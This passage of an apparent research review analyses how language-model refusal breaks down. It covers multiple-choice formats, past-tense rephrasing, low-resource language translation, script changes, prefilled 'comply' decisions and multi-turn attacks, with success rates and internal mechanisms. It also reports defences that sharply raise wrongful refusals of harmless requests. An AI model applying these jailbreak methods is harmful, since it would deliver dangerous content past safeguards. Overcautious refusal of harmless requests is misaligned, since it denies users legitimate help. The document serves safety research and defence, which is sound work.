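Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, looked for an internal explanation in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They asked the models questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused when given the options, even on questions that Llama usually refused without them. Llama was also about as accurate on the multiple-choice versions of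 those questions as on questions it never refused. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would refuse the same questions in conversation.

The team then estimated what Llama would output if it had to answer after each layer. For open questions, the probability of a refusal word rose gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, it stayed near zero, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. At layer 11, the activations for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 when the questions were open, but only about 0.035 to 0.038 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Differences in wording and layout could account for some of this gap.

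To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal word rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter and refusing seem to compete in Llama, but the model still hardly ever refused, and the effect in Qwen was weaker. Another possibility is that the model treats a request for a single letter as less harmful than a request for an explanation.

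Epifantsev and colleagues also found that the instruction to answer with a letter is what suppresses refusal, wherever it appears in the prompt. This fits the 2024 claim that anything triggering a non-refusal opening will defeat shallow alignment. But the 2024 paper did not mention answer formats, and the internal explanation came after Chen and colleagues had shown that the attack works.

### Using the opening for defence

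If the first tokens largely determine the rest of the answer, a developer can use them to make the model safer. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to start every reply with a short assessment of what the user wants and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. They aimed to stop multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. In one version of the training, which required no judge, the model earned a reward if its final decision matched the known nature of the conversation and an actual reply followed.

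Across five tests of multi-turn attacks, this version raised the average share of safe answers from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3 8B. Asking the untrained models to use the same format raised it to 66.3% and 71.8%, so training produced most of the gain on Llama but slightly less than half of it on Qwen. On the hardest test, which contains jailbreaks written by people, the trained Llama gave safe answers only 58.5% of the time. Wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, also rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen.

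Ma and colleagues report that when they forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training. The defence works because the reply depends on the decision, but someone who can prefill the answer could write "comply" as the decision instead. A similar attack has already succeeded on GPT-OSS 120B, which usually begins its reasoning with a brief safety check. When Struppek and colleagues supplied a completed check with the verdict that the request was safe, the model gave harmful answers to 92.2% of requests.

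## Harmful requests rephrased in the past tense

A month after the papers on the refusal direction and shallow safety alignment, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, July 2024) described a much simpler jailbreak. The attacker turns the request into a question about the past, much as "Give me a recipe for bread" might become "How did people bake bread?" This requires no access to the weights and no control over how the answer begins. Models often answered such questions after refusing the original requests.

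Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 harmful requests from ten categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrased each request up to 20 times, and the attack succeeded if a judge ruled any of the resulting answers harmful. The main judge, GPT-4, scored answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as harmful. A second judge, Llama-3 70B, required the answer to give specific details. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, including those for a control experiment with future-tense questions.

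| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |
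| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 50 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 50 | 56 |

R2D2's developers had trained it to resist GCG suffixes, yet it was the most vulnerable model in the table when GPT-4 judged the responses. Llama-3 was the least vulnerable, but it was the only model tested with a long safety-focused system prompt, which the researchers borrowed from Llama-2. They added the two o1 reasoning models in a later version of the paper.

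Newer models had become resistant to older attacks but not to the past-tense attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried GCG suffixes that other researchers had optimised on Vicuna. According to the Llama-3 judge, these succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Why 20 attempts did not break everything

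The increase from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o compares a direct request with up to 20 rephrasings, so repetition accounts for some of it. But a single rephrasing already succeeded on 57% of the requests. If every request had the same 57% chance on each of 20 independent attempts, the chance of breaking a given request would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.57)^{20} \approx 0.99999995$$

All 100 requests should then have succeeded. Twelve did not, so the odds of success must differ greatly between requests. To have at least a 50% chance of failing all 20 attempts, a request must have at most about a 3.4% chance of succeeding on each one.

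Many of the requests probably fell between easily breakable and unbreakable, with the model usually refusing them but answering now and then. If 12 requests could never succeed and the other 88 all had equal odds, each attempt on those 88 would succeed about 65% of the time (57/88), and the total would come within half a point of 88% by the fifth attempt. In the experiments, the success rates often kept climbing until about the tenth. A patient attacker can break most of the requests in between. At 3.4% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 97% of the time, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 100% on GPT-4o with 100 attempts at each of 50 requests from another collection.

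On most models the attack worked nearly every time for requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but it did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which a model can recognise in any tense. They also noticed that the attack did well when general knowledge was enough but struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This makes sense because a question about how people once did something invites an explanation. That may be all that someone asking about fraud wants, but it is less useful to someone who wants a new piece of abusive writing, and a judge that compares the answer with the original request should score it lower.

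### The future tense and a fix

Rephrasing a direct request as a question about the past changes more than the tense, since the question form may also sound more academic. The future-tense control keeps the question form but changes the tense. On GPT-4o, future-tense questions succeeded on 61% of requests, so most of the increase over direct requests didn't require the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they succeeded on only 5%, compared with 53% for the past tense, so nearly all of the increase there depended on the past tense. The appendix to the conference version prints the past-tense rephrasing instructions where the future-tense ones should be. This is presumably a printing error, since the results differ so much, but readers can't check the exact wording of the future-tense instructions.

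Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons for the gap. Fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

They then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense rephrasings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests and measured how often it wrongly refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics. They kept the number of refusal examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversation examples from about 920 to about 19,300.

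| Refusals in the training mixture | ASR, past tense (%) | Wrong refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Training on a few hundred examples stopped the attack, even on requests that were not in the training data. The model could therefore already detect that these questions were harmful, or could learn to very quickly, but its earlier training had not taught it to refuse them. After this training, it also refused at least a fifth of the harmless requests.

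### What the internal accounts implied

If refusal depends on the refusal direction, a past-tense request that gets an answer should activate that direction only weakly, and someone could have quickly tested this on an open model. But this account gives no reason to expect that changing the tense would work, or that the past tense would work better than the future. The shallow alignment account also does not imply that a model would start to comply when asked a question about history.

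Both accounts therefore failed to anticipate the past-tense attack, though it does not refute either of them. In April 2024, two months before either account, Russinovich and colleagues published Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several innocent questions. They studied prompts and answers rather than model internals, and one of their examples hinted at the later attack by ending with a question in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite Crescendo and show that the past-tense question is often enough without the rest of the conversation.

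Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that the rephrasing works because models represent the past and present tenses differently, whereas they represent the same idea in two languages similarly. They did not examine any activations. The hypothesis is also rather loose, because a model has to represent tense somehow to answer correctly, and that difference would explain the jailbreak only if it affected the part of the model that triggers refusal.

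Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the refusal direction's strength on past-tense requests that succeed, past-tense requests that fail and direct requests. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of rewording. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) broke activations down into interpretable features and found that the features tied to refusal changed when an adversarial paraphrase succeeded but changed little when it failed. Xie and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts made activations less similar to the refusal direction.

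A more recent result suggests that past-tense requests may not follow this pattern. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately while a model read three kinds of jailbreak. A role-play prompt called DAN suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while an attack that disguises the request as code suppressed both. With PAIR, the harmfulness signal fell below zero but the refusal signal was active. PAIR also rewords the request, so it is the closest of the three to past-tense rephrasing. If PAIR can succeed while the refusal signal is active, a past-tense request might too. However, Yu and colleagues had found that successful PAIR prompts moved activations away from refusal, so the prediction is uncertain even for PAIR, where researchers have measured the activations.

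OpenAI shows users a summary of the o1 models' reasoning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, this summary often included an acknowledgement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical. This suggests that the model detected the harm but failed to refuse, although a summary is not a reliable record of what the model computed. Many of the answers were also less useful to an attacker than the ASR suggests, because they gave general advice instead of the requested document or recipe.

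### Looking for the attention heads responsible

The most detailed study of how the past-tense attack works inside models came in September 2025, 14 months after the attack. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to find the attention heads that make the attack work and then train the model not to depend on them. They studied Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B.

First they rephrased the same 100 requests in the past and present tenses, and sorted out two groups. Requests in one group drew refusals in the present tense and harmful answers in the past tense. Requests in the other drew refusals in both. For each group they traced a circuit, meaning the set of connections between the model's components that most affect its output. They scored the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

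$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

$z_u$ is $u$'s output on the past-tense version, and $z'_u$ is its output on the present-tense version. The sum averages how sensitive the output measure $\mathcal{L}$ is to changes in $v$'s input, at $m$ steps between the two versions. In one dimension, if a head's output changes by 2 and the average sensitivity is 0.3, the score is 0.6. A head whose output doesn't change scores zero, however sensitive the rest of the model is to it.

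Park and colleagues then kept the heads that appeared only in the circuits for successful attacks and called them tense-vulnerable heads. Llama had 11, about 1% of its heads.

In the successful group, this comparison confounds tense with the attached answer, which was harmful for the past-tense version and a refusal for the present-tense one. In the failed group, both answers were refusals, so only the tense differed. Removing the heads common to both groups might therefore discard heads that respond to tense and keep heads that help write harmful answers. A further test only moderately supports the tense interpretation. Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell past from present using one head's activations at a time, and on Llama the best two were right 73% and 77% of the time. Tense is explicit in the text, so one might expect a "tense detector" to be more accurate.

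Switching off the heads weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The figures in the table are percentages, with wrong refusals measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models struggle to tell from harmful ones.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, heads off | ASR, after ASGuard | Wrong refusals, before and after ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42 | 29 | 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 |
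| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 41 | 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 | 34 | 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 | 22 | 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 |

Switching off random heads lowered the attack success rate by only 1 or 2 points, so the chosen heads contribute to the attack. But with the chosen heads switched off, the attack kept more than two-thirds of its success rate on Llama and nearly nine-tenths on Gemma. Either most of the mechanism lies outside these heads, or other heads can take over.

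In the full ASGuard method, Park and colleagues first learned multipliers for the vulnerable heads' outputs that made the model refuse past-tense requests. They then fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the multipliers in place, and removed the multipliers afterward. The aim was to teach the model to refuse without relying on those heads. MMLU scores hardly changed, but wrong refusals more than doubled on Llama and rose more than fivefold on Qwen.

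As a control, Park and colleagues ran the same procedure on ten random heads in Llama. The ASR fell to 5%, slightly lower than with the heads they had located, but wrong refusals rose to 89.0%, compared with 66.8% for the located heads. Locating the heads therefore did not make the defence stronger, but it may have limited wrong refusals. The comparison uses only one random draw of heads. The paper also describes no held-out set of requests, so the low ASRs may partly reflect training on the same 100 requests used for testing, a problem that the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment avoided.

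The retrained Llama resisted other attacks too. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for GCG suffixes and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests in formal logic. The three attacks do not seem to share a mechanism, because Park and colleagues located the heads for each one separately and found little overlap. Only one of GCG's four heads was also on the past-tense list, and neither of LogiBreak's two was. A simpler explanation for the added resistance is that the retrained model refuses more requests of every kind, including two-thirds of difficult harmless ones.

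Park and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the model recognises the harm, but that the tense heads signal a historical inquiry and so keep refusal from starting. They did not measure the refusal direction on these requests. They did add a refusal vector to the activations, which left Llama's ASR almost unchanged at 41%. This is very weak evidence that a working refusal direction would fail to stop the attack, because they took the vector from the last layer, which Arditi and colleagues had ruled out in their own search, and adding it didn't increase refusals of openly harmful requests either.

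### Commands and questions

Another explanation is that the refusal direction tracks the form of a request more than its danger. Most harmful requests in the standard test sets are commands to write or explain something. If a model has learned to associate refusal with such commands, a question or statement on the same subject might activate the direction less. In 2026 this register hypothesis (a register is a style of language suited to a situation) had some support from informal work without peer review. But that work computed its direction from stock phrases of refusal and compliance, while Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests, so the two directions may not be the same.

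There are good reasons to doubt the strong version of the hypothesis, that the direction only registers grammar. Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing averages for harmful and harmless instructions, so any difference between commands and other sentences should largely have cancelled out. Adding the direction also made models refuse harmless requests and explain that these were dangerous, which is hard to explain if it only registers grammar.

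A weaker version could still explain part of the past-tense attack. Changing a command into a question about the future raised the ASR on GPT-4o from 1% to 61%, and much of that rise may come from the change of form. The change of form can't explain the further rise to 88%, or Claude's rise from 5% to 53%, because past-tense and future-tense rephrasings are both questions. The missing control is a present-tense question, tested with the same 20 attempts and the same judge. Park and colleagues tried present-tense rephrasings and found requests that models refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, but they don't report how often the present-tense versions succeeded.

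### Newer models

The attack still worked a year later. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, run with some external safeguards relaxed. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well overall than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, they were particularly vulnerable to requests in the past tense. They refused a direct request about promoting racism but gave detailed historical answers when it was rephrased that way. OpenAI cautions that its automatic grader made mistakes, and that the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak test once these were taken into account.

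Rephrasing also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested an adaptive version that adds more historical detail whenever the model refuses and asks for more extreme content once it complies. This version succeeded on 83% of requests to Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 100% to the open model Stable Diffusion XL. The paper also reports lower averages across the three models, 33.8% for a single past-tense rephrasing and 62.3% for the adaptive version, so much of the success comes from persistence and added context. The future tense again did worse than the past. Neither study covers chat models released in 2026, and an image generator's filters may fail for different reasons from a chat model's refusal training.

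## Harmful requests in low-resource languages

Translating a harmful request often got it past refusal, especially in low-resource languages, which offer little text for a model to learn from. Researchers had known this for nine months when Andriushchenko and Flammarion supposed that models represent the same idea similarly in two languages, in which case translation shouldn't work.

Researchers define "low-resource" differently. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) applies the term to languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Another method sorts languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much data exists for them. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's class. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal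 across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba in class 2 and Belarusian in class 3.

### The attacks of October 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent each version to GPT-4 once, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it engaged with the request on topic. They put nonsense, and answers that neither helped nor refused, in a separate "unclear" group. The figures are percentages of the 520 requests.

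| Language | Success | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

Success rates ranged from 2.3% to 13.3% in four mid-resource languages and from 0.6% to 6.5% in four high-resource ones. The best-known figure from the paper, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. By the same measure, 21.9% succeeded in the mid-resource group and 11.0% in the high-resource group. If success in one low-resource language had been unrelated to success in the others, about 84% of requests would have succeeded in at least one, so trying more languages helped the attacker almost as much as independent attempts would have.

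The same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, distinguished between users, who can bypass refusal accidentally by asking in a language other than English, and attackers, who can do so deliberately by combining a translated request with instructions meant to defeat refusal. In the deliberate case, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 80.92% of the time and GPT-4 40.71%. Those rates measure translation and the malicious instructions together, so they don't show the effect of translation alone.

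Yong and colleagues wrote that they had shown how the attack works but not why. They suspected that safety training covers fewer languages than the model can use. The refusal direction paper appeared eight months later, so its account of refusal could explain the attack only after the fact.

### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found evidence against the obvious internal explanation for these jailbreaks, which is that a model learns to refuse separately in each language and learns it badly in some. They built a dataset called PolyRefuse by translating the requests that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 languages, from German and Chinese to Thai and Yoruba. They then computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it while models answered 572 harmful requests in each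 language. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, classified the answers after they were translated into English.

Removing the English refusal direction made the models comply far more often in every language where they had refused. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and compliance generally approached or exceeded 90%. In Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, removing the English direction raised the rate to 87%. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance rate to zero in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

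So the models share one refusal direction across languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weaker separation: in many languages, harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in activation space, and the model can't tell them apart reliably. They measured this with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a request's average distance from others of its own kind and $b$ its average distance from the other kind, its score is

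$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 8$ and $b = 10$, the score is 0.2. With $a = 5$ and the same $b$, the groups are more compact and the score is 0.5. The table lists the average scores beside the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

| Language | Llama-3.1 8B: not refused | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B: not refused | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: not refused | Separation |
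|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

On Gemma, the worse the separation between harmful and harmless requests, the more often the model complies with harmful ones, as the explanation predicts. On the other two models, Yoruba has the best separation score after English but by far the most failures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. They may be right, but that would mean the score can't be used to predict which language will fail.

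### How a request can miss a working direction

A model may have a working refusal direction and still fail to refuse a harmful request because the request doesn't activate the direction strongly enough. Suppose the model refuses whenever the activation's component along the direction exceeds 3. In English, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 0. In Yoruba, the averages are 2 and −3. The gap is the same in both languages, but the typical harmful Yoruba request falls below the threshold, so the model answers it. Removing the direction sets every component to 0 and stops refusals in both languages. Adding 2 to the component for every Yoruba request makes the model refuse the typical harmful request while still answering the typical harmless one.

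If the problem were poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, the Yoruba averages might be 2 for harmful and 1 for harmless. Adding 2 would then raise the typical harmless request to the threshold, and the model would start refusing ordinary questions.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argued for the threshold explanation. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers then computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and used the AUC to measure how well it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in the other languages. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random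 harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Most languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the models seldom refused.

Harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, as in the first example. Adding the direction brought back many refusals, and the low-resource languages needed more of it. But the threshold doesn't explain every failure to refuse. Aziz and colleagues built a defence that adds the direction whenever a small classifier flags a request as harmful. Qwen still didn't refuse some harmful requests under this defence, and the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8% of them.

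Balani and Panda objected in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (September 2026) that the harmless requests in such tests are too easy to tell from harmful ones. An instruction to plan a crime differs from an ordinary instruction in many superficial ways, and a classifier can score well by picking up on those. They trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless instructions and then with harmless requests worded like harmful ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.993 for French, but from 0.991 to 0.786 for Swahili and from 0.977 to 0.561 for Amharic, which is close to guessing.

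Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Telugu and Vietnamese translations were of similar quality by an automatic measure, but the AUC fell by 0.208 for Telugu and 0.019 for Vietnamese. The paper describes even its 200 "harmful" look-alike prompts as safe, which is probably a mistake; if the description were accurate, the test wouldn't measure harmfulness. The classifiers were also trained only on English, so they might miss information about harmfulness that the model still encodes elsewhere for Amharic requests.

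### Minionese

In *Minionese* (July 2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra had already paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length, replacing only the harmful phrases. They turned these pairs into 55,440 prompts, using 18 languages in four resource tiers and four methods: ordinary translation, translating only the words that made the request harmful, writing the request in another script, and translating it back and forth.

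With ordinary translation, Llama-3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the highest-resource tier of languages and more than 70% in the two lowest, including every request in Yoruba. Changing the script defeated Llama's refusal on 99% of Korean requests, although Korean is not a low-resource language, and on none of the French ones. A theory based only on how much data a language has would not predict this difference.

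Ifebi and colleagues found two kinds of failure inside the models. In the three higher tiers, classifiers could detect harmfulness with an AUC of at least 0.85, but in the third tier the models often complied anyway. They call this subthreshold activation, and it is essentially the explanation that Aziz and colleagues had published a month earlier. In the lowest tier, detection deteriorated, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak in these languages leaves the refusal direction intact but deprives it of input.

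This partly reconciles the earlier results. Harmfulness looked easy to detect in every language when the harmless requests were obviously different from the harmful ones. When the two were similar, detection still worked in languages with plenty of data but failed in those with the least. A model may therefore detect that a Yoruba request mentions something dangerous, but not whether the user wants to do it or prevent it.

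The evidence for other parts of the mechanism is weaker. Ifebi and colleagues compared the directions that represent harmfulness in each language with those for English, and found angles of 85° to 90° in the lowest tier, where 90° means no overlap. But even the highest tier had angles of 40° to 65°. Each estimate uses 770 requests and activations with thousands of dimensions, so some of the angle may be estimation error. Across languages, the strengths of the harmfulness and refusal signals were negatively correlated on two models (−0.79 and −0.68) but positively correlated on the third (+0.53). Ifebi and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, since they did not change the activations to test whether this affected refusals.

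### Forecasts for untested languages

These explanations would be more useful if developers could use them to predict in which untested languages refusal will fail. In October 2026, Ivanova gave Wang and colleagues' account its clearest test so far by adding Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the same method on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table also includes each language's resource class.

| Language | Resource class | Separation | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
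|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5 |
| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9 |

Ranking the languages by separation gives almost the same order as ranking them by refusal, with only Tajik and Bashkir reversed. Resource class does just as well, and anyone can look it up without running the model. Ivanova measured separation and refusal in the same study, so she did not publish a forecast before checking it. None of these papers names languages in advance and tests them afterwards.

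The claim of a shared direction did better. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had claimed that a direction from a language with reliable refusals would work in others. On the three new languages, removing the English direction raised compliance to between 98% and 100%. Because Bashkir and Tajik started so high, Ivanova also calculated how much of the available room each removal used up, where $c$ is the compliance rate:

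$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Intervening with the English direction raised compliance on Bashkir requests from 0.879 to 0.977. This is only 10 points, but the effect was large because it removed $(0.977 - 0.879)/(1 - 0.879)$, or about 81%, of the remaining non-compliance. A direction computed from Bashkir requests had almost no effect on English and lowered compliance on Bashkir. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who had limited their claim to languages in which the model reliably refuses. Their prediction held on new languages, but it applies to editing activations and doesn't cover which translated prompts will work.

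Aziz and colleagues ran a similar practical test, setting up their defence with examples only from high-resource languages and applying it to six low-resource ones. They measured how much more often a model refused harmful requests than harmless ones. With the defence, this gap grew from 15.3 to 38.6 percentage points on Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 on Gemma, but shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 on Llama. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, the gap on Llama rose to 41.5. An internal measurement from high-resource languages can therefore help in low-resource ones, but a developer would have to test each model to find out whether it does.

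### Translations that judges count as jailbreaks

All of this assumes that a model has helped the attacker whenever it doesn't refuse. Nguyen and colleagues cast doubt on this in October 2026, when they compared eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. For the translation attack, they used Yong and colleagues' four low-resource languages and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of them. They tested 50 requests on each model, for a total of 150 cases.

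The translation attack succeeded 144 times (96.0%) according to a keyword rule, 94 times (62.7%) according to a trained classifier, and 4 times (2.7%) according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. It was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third.

Nguyen and colleagues read the final Vicuna answers that the classifier's selection procedure picked and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had processed the request as a translation task. The keyword rule counts these answers as jailbreaks because they contain no apology, but they give the attacker no information beyond what was in the request.

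The model judge may be too strict. It rates specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5 and computes

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5. Ratings of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail, while 4 and 3 give 0.625 and pass. Nobody has checked this judge against human labels for these attacks, so 2.7% is not necessarily the true rate. But the back-translations alone show that 96.0% is far too high for an attack success rate (ASR) that is supposed to measure harmful answers.

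The original GPT-4 result is much more reliable. Yong and colleagues labelled the answers by hand and put unclear back-translations in a separate group. Had they counted everything except refusals as a success, the success rate in Hmong would have been 95.4% instead of 28.9%. GPT-4 was also far more capable than the small models in the 2026 comparison, and many of its answers were coherent and harmful after translation. Their standard was still fairly lenient, since an answer had to be on topic but not necessarily useful. They noticed that answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those from AIM, a role-play jailbreak in English. With one attempt per request, AIM succeeded on 55.8% of requests, slightly more than Zulu did.

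The problem is more serious for the internal studies. Wang, Ivanova, Aziz, Ifebi and their colleagues mostly measured whether models refused, which is a sensible way to study refusal but can't distinguish a harmful answer from a confused one. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, but their filter accepted any sufficiently long answer in English or the target language, so a back-translation could pass. Ivanova's results for Belarusian are more reassuring. The model failed to refuse 24% of requests and its ASR was 16%, so WildGuard classified most of the unrefused answers as harmful.

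In the lowest-resource languages, the models may not understand the requests well enough to help. Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on a translated version of MMLU, and it scored between 26% and 28% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. A model that understands a language this poorly has little ability to refuse selectively, but it may also have little harmful information to give. The mechanistic accounts explain why it doesn't refuse, but a successful jailbreak also requires a harmful answer that is useful.

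Translation alone now seems much less effective against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, using 47 requests whose machine translations had scored well for quality, and checked the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. They contrast this with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. That figure is close to Deng's average for deliberate attacks, so it probably comes from prompts that included malicious instructions, which would make the comparison overstate the improvement.

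Spreading the request over several messages worked much better, but it also worked in English. When people conducted these conversations, they obtained harmful answers 88.1% of the time in English, 89.4% in Afrikaans, 63.3% in Kiswahili, 61.7% in isiZulu and 58.0% in isiXhosa. Switching to a low-resource language usually made attacks on these models less successful.

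## Representation rerouting and the attacks that broke it

Conversations like those that Marx and Dunaiski's testers held also defeated representation rerouting, or circuit breakers, a defence whose designers had argued that it would work regardless of the type of attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it in June 2024, the same month as the papers on the refusal direction and shallow safety alignment. Those two papers explain how a model comes to stop refusing. Rerouting targets the next stage by disrupting the activations the model uses to write a harmful answer.

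### How rerouting changes a model

The training uses two sets of text. For the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write harmful requests and answers across many categories of harm. They discarded examples that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as it did before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, the retain set also includes refusals.

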